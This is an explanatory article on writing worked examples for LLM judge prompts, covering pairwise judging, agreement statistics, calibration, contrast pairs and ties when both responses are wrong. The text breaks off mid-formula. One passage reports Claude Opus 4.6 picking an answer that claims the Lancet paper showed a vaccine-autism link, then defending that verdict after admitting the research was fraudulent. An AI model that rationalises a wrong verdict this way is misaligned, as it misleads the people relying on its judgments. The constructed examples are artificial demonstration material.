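# Few-shot examples in LLM judge prompts, including ties when both responses are wrong

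## How an LLM judge works and where examples enter its prompt

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades or compares the outputs of other models in place of human raters. The person running the evaluation sends the judge a prompt containing a question, one or more responses, and instructions for assessing them. The judge replies with a score or a verdict, usually after a short explanation. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, called this approach "LLM-as-a-judge" and used it because human ratings are slow and expensive, and because open-ended questions have no single reference answer that a simple program could match.

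The prompt can also include a few worked examples (also called few-shot examples or demonstrations), each with a question, one or more responses, and a verdict that someone has already decided. A prompt with only instructions is zero-shot. Worked examples are of interest because LLM judges tend to reward polish, meaning fluency, formatting, length, a confident tone and citations, even when the response is wrong. Both-wrong pairs, in which neither response gives a correct answer or does what the user asked, are particularly difficult because little besides polish is left to compare. Anyone writing a judge prompt or deciding whether to trust one therefore needs to know what to put in the examples, which verdict they should give for both-wrong pairs, and how to tell whether they work.

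Benchmarks are the most familiar use of LLM judges. In MT-bench (Zheng and colleagues), GPT-4 compares or scores models' answers to 80 two-turn questions in eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. Developers also use judges to produce training data, by having the judge pick the better of two responses and training a model towards the winner. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes judges as a scalable source of supervision for such training, and *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists this training beside model evaluation among the applications of pairwise judging. Safety testing, including developers' pre-release tests, is another use. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) had three LLM judges check responses to users showing signs of psychosis, and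 compared their majority vote with a human consensus. When a judge rewards a confident falsehood, a benchmark ranks a model wrongly, but a training run teaches the model to produce more falsehoods.

### Pairwise and pointwise judging

In pairwise judging, the model receives a question with two responses and answers "A", "B" or, if the prompt allows it, "tie". In pointwise judging, it receives one response and scores it, for instance from 1 to 10. Li and colleagues write both as one function, R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the Cs are the candidate responses and R is the result. The number of responses, n, is 1 for pointwise judging and 2 for pairwise.

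Pointwise judging takes one call per response, so it needs far fewer calls than pairwise judging when there are many models. Comparing every pair among n models takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons per question, which is 15 for six models and 190 for twenty. Zheng and colleagues warn that separate scores may miss small differences between two responses and tend to shift when the judge model changes. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) also reports score inflation and high variance. However, two pointwise scores of 2 out of 10 mean that both responses are bad, while a pairwise tie could mean that both are excellent or that both are useless.

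Designers also choose which verdicts to allow. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes three options: only A or B, A or B plus "tie" or "unclear", or a graded scale of preference. A prompt that forbids ties forces the judge to pick a winner even when both responses are wrong.

### The parts of a pairwise prompt

The default MT-bench prompt is a good specimen, because it is short and later prompts resemble it.

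| Part | Content in the prompt of Zheng and colleagues | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Role | An impartial judge of two AI assistants' responses | How strict to be |
| Criteria | Which assistant follows the instructions and answers the question better, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail | Which factor wins when two of them conflict |
| Warnings | Ignore the order and length of the responses and the assistants' names | What to do about tone, formatting and citations |
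| Worked examples | None by default; three in a variant | |
| New pair | The question, then the two answers between marked boundaries | |
| Verdict format | A short explanation, then A, B, or C for a tie, in double square brackets | When a tie is the right verdict |

The criteria row causes most of the problems. It lists accuracy as one of six unranked factors, and a response can be deep, creative and detailed but false. More recent prompts vary the wording but keep the three verdicts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same three letters in its pairwise template. The generic prompt in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) instructs the judge to pick the more "helpful, correct, harmless, and instruction-following" answer and to return only A, B or tie, in a machine-readable format.

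Zheng and colleagues give an example where the default prompt fails because both responses are wrong. The question asks for the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which is $280. One response gives $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 correctly calculated the subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but then wrote that they add up to $295 and judged the second response correct. It answered $280 when the researchers asked it the question separately, so the wrong answers in the prompt caused its error.

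That pair could become a worked example. Its author would write down the question and the two responses, explain that the total is $280 and that neither response gives it, and end with the verdict such pairs should receive, in the exact format the prompt specifies. The example would then go between the instructions and the new pair.

Zheng and colleagues' few-shot prompt used three examples, one in which A is better, one in which B is better, and one tie. GPT-3.5 and Vicuna (a smaller open chatbot) generated the answers and GPT-4 generated the judgments, so the examples reflected GPT-4's standard rather than a human's. Adding the examples made verdicts more consistent when the order of the two responses was swapped. But each call cost four times as much, and the researchers were unsure whether the examples would introduce new biases. They kept the zero-shot prompt as their default.

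### In-context learning

Examples in a prompt do not train the model. Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and those stay fixed while it judges. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that presented GPT-3, uses the term in-context learning for a process in which the model reads an instruction, some demonstrations of a task or both, and then completes a further instance by predicting what text comes next.

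For a judge this can be written as

v ~ p_θ( · | I, E, x, y_A, y_B)

where v is the explanation and verdict, θ the weights, I the instructions, E the worked examples, x the new question, and y_A and y_B its two responses. The model draws its output from a probability distribution that depends on everything to the right of the bar. In zero-shot judging E is empty. Adding examples changes E and nothing else, which has some practical consequences. The examples have to go out again with every call, and someone pays for them every time. Nothing carries over from one judgment to the next. And the model conditions on the whole text of an example, not only on the lesson its author had in mind: if the winning response is the longer one in every example, that regularity is in E as well.

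Brown and colleagues measured how much demonstrations improve GPT-3's performance. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one, and 71.2% with as many as fitted into the prompt. The benefit often grew with model size. On some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-3 performed poorly even with demonstrations. GPT-3 was not further trained to follow instructions, so its gains are a poor guide to how much examples will help a current judge.

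It is less clear why the method works. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one from its training, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, lists several competing accounts, from Bayesian inference to a kind of implicit gradient descent. If the model mostly recognises tasks, examples should be better at conveying a format and a standard than at supplying facts. An example about book prices may get a judge to check the arithmetic before the prose, but it will not supply unrelated facts, such as the boiling point of ethanol.

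### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

The usual measure of a judge is agreement, the share of its verdicts that match human or ground-truth labels. Some matches come about by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for them:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random while keeping their own overall rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

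*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an example in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces. Both call 6 of them abnormal, both call 11 normal, and they differ on 3, so the observed agreement is p_o = 17/20 = 0.85. One obstetrician calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, so the agreement expected by chance is p_e = 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52, and κ = (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69. When a human and a judge choose among A, B and tie, the sum for p_e has a third term.

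The gap between raw agreement and kappa widens when one label dominates. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study with 0.80 raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data. A judge's agreement with humans also needs to be compared with how often humans agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an LLM judge agreed with human annotators on 86.7% of items (κ = 0.71), and the annotators agreed with each other on 88.9% (κ = 0.76), which leaves the judge little room to improve by that measure.

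Counting ties lowers the agreement rate. On the first-turn questions of MT-bench, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes excluding ties and 66% including them. Two humans agreed with each other on 81% and 63%, respectively. The counted ties include cases in which GPT-4 contradicted itself after a position swap, when it judged the same pair again with the responses in opposite order.

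However, neither statistic reliably shows when a judge mishandles ties. If humans label 100 pairs as 45 wins for A, 45 wins for B and 10 ties, a judge could get every win right but never answer tie, splitting those ten pairs evenly between A and B. Agreement would be 90% and kappa 0.82, which both look excellent, but the judge would be wrong on every tie. Vanbelle and colleagues describe a remedy called specific agreement. For ties, it is twice the number of pairs that both raters call a tie, divided by the total number of ties they give. Specific agreement for ties in this example is zero.

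### Two meanings of calibration

People who work on LLM judges use "calibration" for two things. One is showing the judge decided cases beforehand so that it applies the intended standard. The other is correcting its scores afterwards with human-labelled data, without changing the judge itself. In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, Morandi (2026) describes keeping a cheap judge despite its bias and using a modest set of items with known true scores to fit a conversion from raw scores to estimated human ratings. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) does something similar for pairwise judging, adjusting the judge's confidence in the first answer within groups of pairs that a known bias affects. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) correct only the overall accuracy figure, using estimates of how often the judge passes wrong responses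 and fails right ones. This can correct a benchmark average, but it doesn't change individual verdicts, so it doesn't help a developer who wants to train on them.

Both kinds of calibration use human labels, but the same labeled item cannot be used for both. If a pair's verdict is already in the prompt, the judge's result on that pair is not evidence of how it handles new pairs.

Calibration by example is much older than language models, and testing organisations have long used it to train human essay graders. *Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, 2010) describes the routine at ETS, the American organisation behind the GRE. Trainees first study sample responses that already have scores, focusing on why each response earned its score. They then practise on other responses that experts have scored. Finally, each trainee scores a calibration set alone. Those who fail get retraining and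 one more attempt, and a second failure bars them from scoring for that shift. Graders who pass must recalibrate at the start of every shift because standards drift.

The US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs the national school assessment, gives scorers a final test of two sets of 10 to 12 papers, according to its *Qualifying Sets*. Scorers must match the pre-assigned scores exactly on 90% of papers for two-point questions, 80% for three-point questions and 70% for longer scales. For some subjects, the sets include both a high and a low example of the same score. There is some evidence that this kind of training works on people. In the ETS study *Qualifying Essay Readers for an Online Scoring Network (OSN)*, readers scored essays before and after standard training, and many of the inexperienced ones ended up about as accurate as experienced readers.

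Worked examples in a judge prompt correspond to the pre-scored samples at the start of that routine. The counterpart of the qualifying test is a separate set of pairs with known verdicts, which is easy to skip because the prompt runs without it. McClellan warns that two raters who agree may both be wrong in the same way, so consistency between raters cannot replace a check against correct scores. This applies to human and LLM graders alike.

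In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave human graders and an LLM judge the same two example essays, with suggested scores and reasons. Students in the experiment wrote essays on blockchain, carbon capture and gene editing. Human graders with a master's degree or doctorate reviewed the examples, then scored the students' essays from 0 to 10. Contractor and Reyes also put the examples in the prompt of Claude Fable 5.1, which graded every essay in six separate calls, five for single qualities such as accuracy and one for overall quality. Every call included the examples, so the experiment cannot show how much they changed Claude's scores. The stronger example scored between 6 and 9 on the various qualities and the weaker one between 4 and 8, so neither the human graders nor Claude had an example of a failing essay.

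## Writing examples that put accuracy and instructions before polish

Before writing examples to correct a judge's preference for polish, it helps to know how strong that preference is and when it changes a verdict. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five LLM judges 50 pairs of responses, ten each on maths, coding, factual questions, creative writing and following instructions. The two responses in each pair had the same content, but one was in markdown (headings, bullet points, bold text) and the other in plain prose, so the right verdict was always a tie. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, which separates a preference for markdown from a tendency to choose whichever response comes first.

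Soumik measured each judge's preference for markdown as the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the judge chose markdown every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3-70B 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10. The preference was weakest in creative writing and much stronger on questions with right answers. On factual questions, it ranged from 0.40 for GPT-4o to 1.00 for Claude Sonnet 4.

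Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it might be reasonable. To check, Soumik and a volunteer each read 30 of the pairs and picked the response they would rather use. They chose markdown 57% of the time. GPT-4o chose it on 53% of the same pairs, and the other four judges on 73% to 97%. The human figure is rough, because it comes from only two readers, who agreed on just 53% of the pairs, but the true rate is unlikely to be as high as 97%. Soumik ran the models between April and June 2025, so current ones may differ.

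A judge's preference for polish, such as markdown, matters more if it makes the judge choose a wrong answer over a correct one than if it only decides between equally good answers. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with newer judges. An LLM rewrote wrong answers to add fabricated citations, confident phrasing or textbook formatting, and rewrote the correct answers to sound plainer or less sure. There were 500 pairs for each kind of polish. The judges saw each pair once with a standard prompt and once with a warning that described the bias in question. The table gives the share of pairs on which each judge chose the correct answer, without and then with the warning.

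| Polish on the wrong answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citations | 78.8%, 90.6% | 71.2%, 82.8% | 51.0%, 74.8% |
| Confident phrasing | 99.0%, 99.0% | 92.4%, 96.0% | 92.8%, 96.4% |
| Textbook formatting | 97.6%, 96.8% | 95.2%, 94.6% | 91.2%, 90.8% |

Judges rarely preferred a wrong answer for its formatting or confident tone, but they often preferred one with fabricated citations, and Gemma did no better than chance on those. These results probably overstate the judges' accuracy, since even the standard prompt made factual correctness the main criterion, which the MT-bench prompt does not. Even so, for a current judge, a wrong answer with an invented source is likely to be a more useful example than one with bullet points. The warning takes only a few lines of prompt and closed much of the gap, so it is worth adding before any examples.

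Ignoring the user's instruction is a separate fault, and the best-known test of it is LLMBar. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) presents its 419 pairs, in which one response does what the user asked and the other does not. In 319 of them, the adversarial set, the failing response tends to look better. To make these, the researchers most often took an instruction and found a similar but different one in the same dataset. They then paired a weak model's answer to the first with a better writer's answer to the second. One instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The right response is just "96", while the other explains the general formula in full sentences without calculating the number. The researchers dropped pairs that most of their ChatGPT-based judgments got right, then checked the rest by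 hand.

In 2023, GPT-4 chose the right response on 73% of the adversarial pairs with a basic prompt and on 81% when the prompt included rules that put the instruction first. Human experts agreed with each other on 95%. Later models do better, though not uniformly. On 200 LLMBar pairs, Soumik measured 83.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 74% for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude's score rose to 87% when the prompt required step-by-step analysis before the verdict.

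A judge can identify a flaw in a response and still choose that response. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, asked a pairwise judge, apparently GPT-3.5-Turbo, to list the strengths and weaknesses of both responses before choosing. They read 100 explanations that ended in the wrong verdict, and in 64 of them the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the response it chose. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, GPT-3.5-Turbo was right 36% of the time when it compared two responses and 52% when it scored each one separately. The gap was much smaller for GPT-4o, which was right 86% and 88% of the time. If a judge identifies a flaw but gives it too little weight, a worked example can show how much the flaw should count.

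### Whether instructions or facts come first

"Accuracy and instructions before polish" leaves open which of the first two wins when they conflict. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeBench*, propose a strict order. The judge first asks whether a response follows the instruction, then whether its facts and logic are right, and considers style only when the responses are level on both. Their example is the question "What is the capital of Spain?" with the responses "1+1=2" and "Barcelona". The first is true but has nothing to do with the question. The second attempts the question and gets it wrong, and they hold that it should win. (Neither response is Madrid, so a judge that can declare a tie has that option too.)

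The standard pairwise prompt of Yin and colleagues makes factual correctness the primary objective and doesn't mention instructions. The rules of Zeng and colleagues put precise execution of the instruction first and list accuracy after helpfulness.

The two orders usually give the same verdict, but Yin and colleagues report a pair of responses on which they can differ. The question is what link Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism confirmed. One response hesitantly says that there is no link between the MMR vaccine and autism. The other says that the 1998 paper documented a link between vaccination and autism. The paper never confirmed any link, and the journal later retracted it, so the researchers count the hesitant response as correct. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the other response. When it then had to check its verdict for bias, it noted that the research was fraudulent but defended the choice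 because that response "more directly answers the question as posed".

That case is a little muddy, since rejecting a false premise is also a way of answering. A cleaner one is easy to make up. A user asks, "In one word, what is the capital of Australia?" Response A is "Sydney." Response B is "The capital of Australia is Canberra." If instructions come first and include every detail of form, A wins because it is one word long. If facts come first, B wins. Hardly anyone would want A to win, which suggests that JudgeBench's first step works only if "following the instruction" means attempting the task, as in the Spain example. Limits on length and format then need a place of their own, lower down. A written rule along these lines gives sensible verdicts on both pairs:

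1. Prefer the response that attempts what the user asked for.
2. If both do, prefer the one whose facts and reasoning are correct.
3. If both are correct, prefer the one that keeps to the stated limits, such as length or format.
4. Consider style only if the two are still level.

This order won't suit every use. If a program reads the output and crashes on anything longer than one word, the length limit may deserve second place. The people running the evaluation should choose an order, write it down and keep every example consistent with it.

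Putting the wrong priority first for a task can make a judge less accurate. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to write reusable guidance for judges, based on 100 decided cases from each domain of a benchmark. The guidance covered, among other things, when to put factuality or instruction-following first. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, guidance developed on factuality cases raised accuracy on factuality by 23% compared with no guidance, but lowered it by 8% on "focus", a domain that tests whether the judge prefers answers that stay on topic. Guidance developed on focus cases lowered accuracy on factuality by 21%. The study tested written guidance rather than worked examples, but examples also carry priorities, so it would be unwise to reuse a set written for factual questions on another task without checking it.

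### Building a contrast pair

A contrast pair is a worked example in which only one difference between the responses can account for the verdict. It should start with a preference that fits into one sentence, such as "a correct year beats a well-presented wrong one". One preference per example is enough. If the losing response is wrong, too long and rude, the example doesn't show the judge which fault decided the verdict.

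The preference also has to rest on more than taste. Zeng and colleagues discarded a pair in which the user wanted a yes-or-no question and the two responses asked about having lunch and attending a meeting. Both were fine, yet the original dataset named a winner. Some pairs they kept are still debatable. Jeong and colleagues discuss one from LLMBar in which the user wants a witty headline summarising an article about a study that found spinach increases intelligence. The label favours "Spinach: The New Brain Food, or Just Another Leafy Green?" over "Spinach It To Win: Eating Spinach Can Boost Your Brain Power!" A reasonable reader could pick either, and the second arguably summarises the article better, so the pair would make a poor worked example.

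The losing response should be the more polished one. If the winner is both correct and better presented, the presentation explains the verdict as well as the correctness does. The first example in Zeng and colleagues' few-shot prompt has this problem. The user wants a brief description of an ophthalmologist's job. One response gives a professional summary, and the other describes a doctor who "pokes and prods at your eyes". The professional one wins, but a judge that cared only about tone would have chosen it too. Their second example is better. A struggling PhD student asks for practical advice, and a warm, encouraging response with no advice loses to a list of concrete steps. Adding these examples made no significant difference to accuracy, although the design of the first is only one possible reason.

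The two responses should otherwise differ as little as possible. Tan and colleagues do this in their benchmark by taking both responses from the same model, so that the right and wrong answers share a style. Someone writing examples by hand can draft one response, copy it, and change only the fact and the presentation. Length is the hardest to hold steady because polish usually adds words, but Yin and colleagues keep it close in one pair, about leaving a phone on charge past 100%. The correct response says in 12 words that nothing in particular happens, and the wrong one takes 15 to cite an invented paper by "Sokolov et al." and claim that the phone will die.

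The author then needs to check the verdict independently, which is easy to neglect when a dataset already supplies a label. A worked example with the wrong label is worse than no example, because it is included in every call to the judge. The winning response to the cube question was originally "144", and Zeng and colleagues corrected it to 96 by hand. Tan and colleagues found that their automatic checker marked some correct answers as wrong because of small formatting differences, so they had a second model check the answers and dropped those on which the model and the checker disagreed.

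The reason should name the deciding error and link it to the verdict. "Response A is less accurate" is too vague. "Response A gives 1991, but the Wall fell in 1989, so B is better" does both. The link was missing in the 64 explanations where the judge noted the flaw but ignored it in the verdict. In Jeong and colleagues' PrePair method, the judge assesses each response separately before comparing them. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 68% to 78%, though GPT-4o barely improved. The reason in a worked example can follow the same order, with a sentence on each response and then the comparison. Jeong and colleagues did not test that version, but it takes no extra effort. If the judge must give its reason before its verdict, the example should do the same.

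The winner should be Response A in some examples and Response B in others. If B always wins, the rule "choose B" fits every example. The simplest way to vary the winner is to swap the two responses in some pairs and then change the letters in the reason and verdict to match, a step people often forget.

A pair used in the prompt can't also serve as a test item, and neither can a close variant of it. If the prompt includes a pair about the Berlin Wall, the test set should exclude versions with the responses swapped or the question reworded. LLMBar is a useful source of examples because the worse response is more polished in many of its pairs, but any pair borrowed from it has to be left out of a later test on LLMBar.

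### Two worked examples

The first example teaches that a correct fact beats a well-presented error.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | In what year did the Berlin Wall fall? |
| Response A | **The Fall of the Berlin Wall** • **Year:** 1991 • **What happened:** East Germany opened its border crossings, and crowds streamed into West Berlin. • **Why it matters:** The event became a symbol of the end of the Cold War. |
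| Response B | 1989 |
| Reason | Response A gives 1991, but the Wall fell in 1989, so A is wrong on the only point the user asked about. Response B gives the correct year. B is better, and A's layout and background do not make up for the error. |
| Verdict | B |

The wrong year is plausible because the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and everything else in Response A is true. A second error, such as the wrong city, would give the judge another reason to reject the response. The example also uses a fact that any current model can recall, because it is meant to show how much an error should count, and doubt about whether the verdict was right would make that less clear.

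The second example teaches that keeping to a stated limit beats elegance when both responses are accurate.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | Summarise this notice in two sentences. "The town library will close on 3 March for repairs to its roof. The work should take six weeks. During that time, readers can borrow and return books at the town hall, which will also open on Saturdays. The library will not charge fines for books due during the closure. The children's reading group will meet at the primary school instead." |
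| Response A | The library will close on 3 March for about six weeks of roof repairs. Meanwhile, readers can use the town hall, including on Saturdays, they won't pay fines on books due then, and the children's reading group will meet at the primary school. |
| Response B | On 3 March the library will close its doors while builders mend the roof above its shelves. The work should take six weeks. In the meantime, the town hall will serve as the town's lending desk, with Saturday hours as well. No reader need fear a fine for a book that falls due while the doors are shut. Young readers will keep their reading group too, which moves to the primary school. |
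| Reason | Both summaries are accurate. Response A has two sentences, as the user asked. Response B has five. A is better because it keeps to the limit, even though B is more elegant. |
| Verdict | A |

The summaries cover the same points, so the judge can't attribute the verdict to missing information. The reason also includes the fact that Response B is better written. Denying this would teach the judge that B's style is bad, when it should learn that style matters less than accuracy and instructions.

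The difference between five sentences and two is easy to verify. With finer limits, a judge can also fail because it miscounts. Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on instructions that placed exact constraints on the words in a response. Its accuracy was 47% with their basic rules and 56% with their best prompt, where guessing would give 50%. Newer models will count better, but if an evaluation depends on exact word counts, a few lines of code will check them more reliably than any judge.

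### What an example can add to a written rule

Examples are most useful for showing a judge how a rule applies to borderline cases. Zeng and colleagues had a rule that a response should contain neither more nor less than the user asked for, which is harder to apply when someone asks for "an example" of artificial intelligence. In a pair that Jeong and colleagues discuss, one response describes a robotic vacuum cleaner, and the other lists self-driving cars, facial recognition, voice assistants and several more. GPT-3.5-Turbo preferred the list as "broader and more comprehensive", but LLMBar labels the vacuum cleaner response as better because the user asked for one example. Many people would still be happy with the list. No short rule will settle every case like this, but a worked example shows the judge how to decide one and gives it something to reason from.

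Two examples on either side of a rule's boundary show more than a single example does. Suppose the user asks for a two-sentence summary of the same library notice. One response keeps to two sentences but wrongly says that the library will close on 13 March, and the other gives the right date but uses three sentences. Under the four-step rule above, the three-sentence response wins. Together with the first library example, this one shows that the length limit decides between two accurate summaries, but keeping to it doesn't make up for a factual error.

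Examples also start from real responses, whereas a rule-writer often has to guess how responses will differ. Yue and colleagues found that when Qwen3-8B wrote criteria from the question alone and then judged by them, its accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark fell from 57% to 51%. In a sample of the failures, the most common problems were missing criteria and criteria that were too rigid or irrelevant. The criteria covered what a good answer might contain in general but often missed how the actual responses differed.

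A rule can cover more cases than an example. The Berlin Wall example alone doesn't show whether the same priority applies to computer code or medical advice, but one sentence in the instructions can cover all of them. So it makes sense to write the rule first and use the examples for cases where someone could read the rule in two ways.

An example can't supply facts that the judge doesn't know. Tan and colleagues built 350 difficult pairs, each containing a right and a wrong answer from GPT-4o to the same question, and compared how well models judged the pairs with how well they solved the questions themselves. Overall, models that struggled to answer the questions also struggled to judge the answers. GPT-4o solved 55% of the questions and judged 57% of the pairs correctly, compared with 65% and 64% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 58% and 57% for Llama 3.1 405B. These models are old, and the two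 rates differed more in some subjects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved 88% of the coding problems but judged only 64% of the coding pairs correctly.

Judges are more accurate when they have the right answer in view. Zeng and colleagues tested judges on two-digit addition in base nine, where the familiar-looking sum is wrong. With general rules, GPT-4 chose the correct answer only 21% of the time. When it had to write its own criteria and answer first, it was right 94% of the time. GPT-4 could already add in base nine but had not done so when given only general rules. A judge that lacks the knowledge needs a reference answer from someone else. The results of Yue and colleagues on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, are consistent with this. Their guidance brought no significant improvement for any judge except DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They attributed the lack of improvement partly to how much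 medical knowledge the task demands and partly to how similar the responses were.

### Preventing the wrong lesson

The shorter response wins in both the Berlin Wall and library examples, a fault that is hard to see in either one alone. A judge could get both right by choosing the shorter response, without checking a fact or reading an instruction.

How much harm this does depends on the judge's existing length bias. Soumik compared short responses, averaging 64 words, with versions that an LLM had padded to an average of 178 words without adding facts. On the same scale from −1 to 1, Llama 3.3-70B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the longer version, with scores between 0.24 and 0.44. GPT-4o had almost no preference, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version, at −0.12. Examples in which brevity always wins might therefore correct Llama's bias and worsen Claude's.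 Length can also be a sign of quality. When Soumik cut thorough answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges correctly preferred the full version in at least 88% of pairs, and a bad set of examples could damage that ability.

A counter-example in which the longer response wins breaks the pattern. For instance, a user asks for the capitals of the four countries of the United Kingdom. Response A names London, Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast in a rambling sentence. Response B is a neat list in bold type with only the first three. Response A wins because B leaves out Belfast.

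Adding that pair removes the length pattern, but the plainer response has still won all three times, because the author followed the advice to make the losing response the more polished one. One exception is enough to break this pattern too, and the library example can provide it. If the user asks for five sentences instead of two, the elegant Response B wins. The responses haven't changed, so only the new instruction can explain the different verdict. The table shows which simple lessons would give the right verdict in each of the four examples.

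| Possible lesson | Berlin Wall | Library, two sentences | UK capitals | Library, five sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the shorter response | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Choose the plainer response | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Choose Response B | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Check the facts, then the stated limits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Patterns like these also arise by chance. Suppose a surface feature, such as greater length, is equally likely to belong to the winner or the loser in each example. The chance that it belongs to the same side in all k examples is 2 × (1/2)^k, which is 1/4 for three examples and 1/8 for four. Responses differ in many ways, including length, headings, citations, tone, first word and use of numbers. With ten independent features, the chance that at least one always belongs to the same side is 1 − (3/4)^10, or about 94%, for three examples and about 74% for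 four.

A capable judge may ignore most of these coincidences, since it can already recognise correct answers fairly well and the written reasons point to the facts. A table like the one above is still useful for any new set of examples, with a row for each feature that might matter. Four examples can't balance every feature, so the first rows should go to those judges are known to favour, such as length, formatting and citations.

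## Deciding the verdict when both responses are wrong

The four-step rule above has a gap when both responses attempt the task and both get the facts wrong. The second step produces no winner and the third doesn't apply, so a judge that goes on to the fourth step will choose based on style. A forced-choice prompt, which forbids ties, leads to the same result more directly.

Suppose two models get the same 20 questions out of 100 wrong, and one of them writes better. A judge that always picks the better-written wrong answer gives that model 20 wins, even though the models are equally accurate.

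Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, allow their judges to answer "no preference" for a similar reason. Their system generates several answers to a problem and runs a knockout tournament in which LLM judges compare two answers at a time. They argue that two answers may be equally correct or equally incorrect, and that forcing a choice between them would add noise. If the votes tie, the system picks one of the two answers at random. When both are equally wrong, a random pick is better than a judge's guess, which can favour the more polished answer.

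Allowing ties can make verdicts less consistent, at least with older judges. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges on general instructions. When the judges could declare ties, their verdicts depended more on the order of the responses and were more likely to be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. A tie option without a clear rule may add to this inconsistency, so the prompt should explain when a tie is right.

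### How often people and LLM judges call ties

People comparing two responses often don't pick a winner. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed about 1.8 million of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024, of which 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad".

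LLM judges can call ties much less often than people do. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) used 5,103 comparisons from Search Arena, a similar site for models that search the web. People called 20.5% of them ties and another 11.4% "both bad". GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% ties, including cases where both responses were poor. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gave GPT-5 the choice of A, B or tie on 7,000 pairs, and it chose tie on 3.9%.

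The prompt may explain part of GPT-4.1's reluctance. It told the judge to begin by "explaining why each answer correctly answers the user question", which assumes that both answers are correct. It recommended a tie only when both responses cited the same sources and gave nearly identical information, a condition that two different wrong answers don't meet.

Judges also name winners when people disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compared each pair of responses. Their LLM judge named a winner in 73.8% of the pairs on which the annotators disagreed and 73.1% of those on which they agreed on a winner. It also named one in 42.6% of the pairs that most annotators called a tie. This judge withheld a winner far more often than GPT-4.1 or GPT-5, so the tendency to name one varies with the judge, the prompt and the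 data. Most of the human disagreements involved matters such as length, format or an ambiguous request, and a split among annotators doesn't mean that both responses are wrong.

A low tie rate isn't necessarily a fault, because a judge that compares two responses directly can detect differences that don't show up in separate scores. When GPT-5 scored Landesberg's responses one at a time, from 0 to 100, it gave both responses the same score in 59.8% of pairs. The reference scores favoured one response in 3,662 of those tied pairs. When GPT-5 compared the responses in these pairs directly, it named a winner in 97.9% of them, and its accuracy was 78.5%.

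These rates cover every kind of pair, so they don't show how often a judge calls a tie when both responses are wrong. But they suggest that a judge won't call many ties unless the prompt gives it a reason to.

### Four rules for a both-wrong pair

Chen and colleagues model the "both are bad" vote with a threshold. If q_A and q_B are the quality of the two answers as the voter sees them, and r is the quality an answer must reach, the voter rejects both when

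max(q_A, q_B) < r

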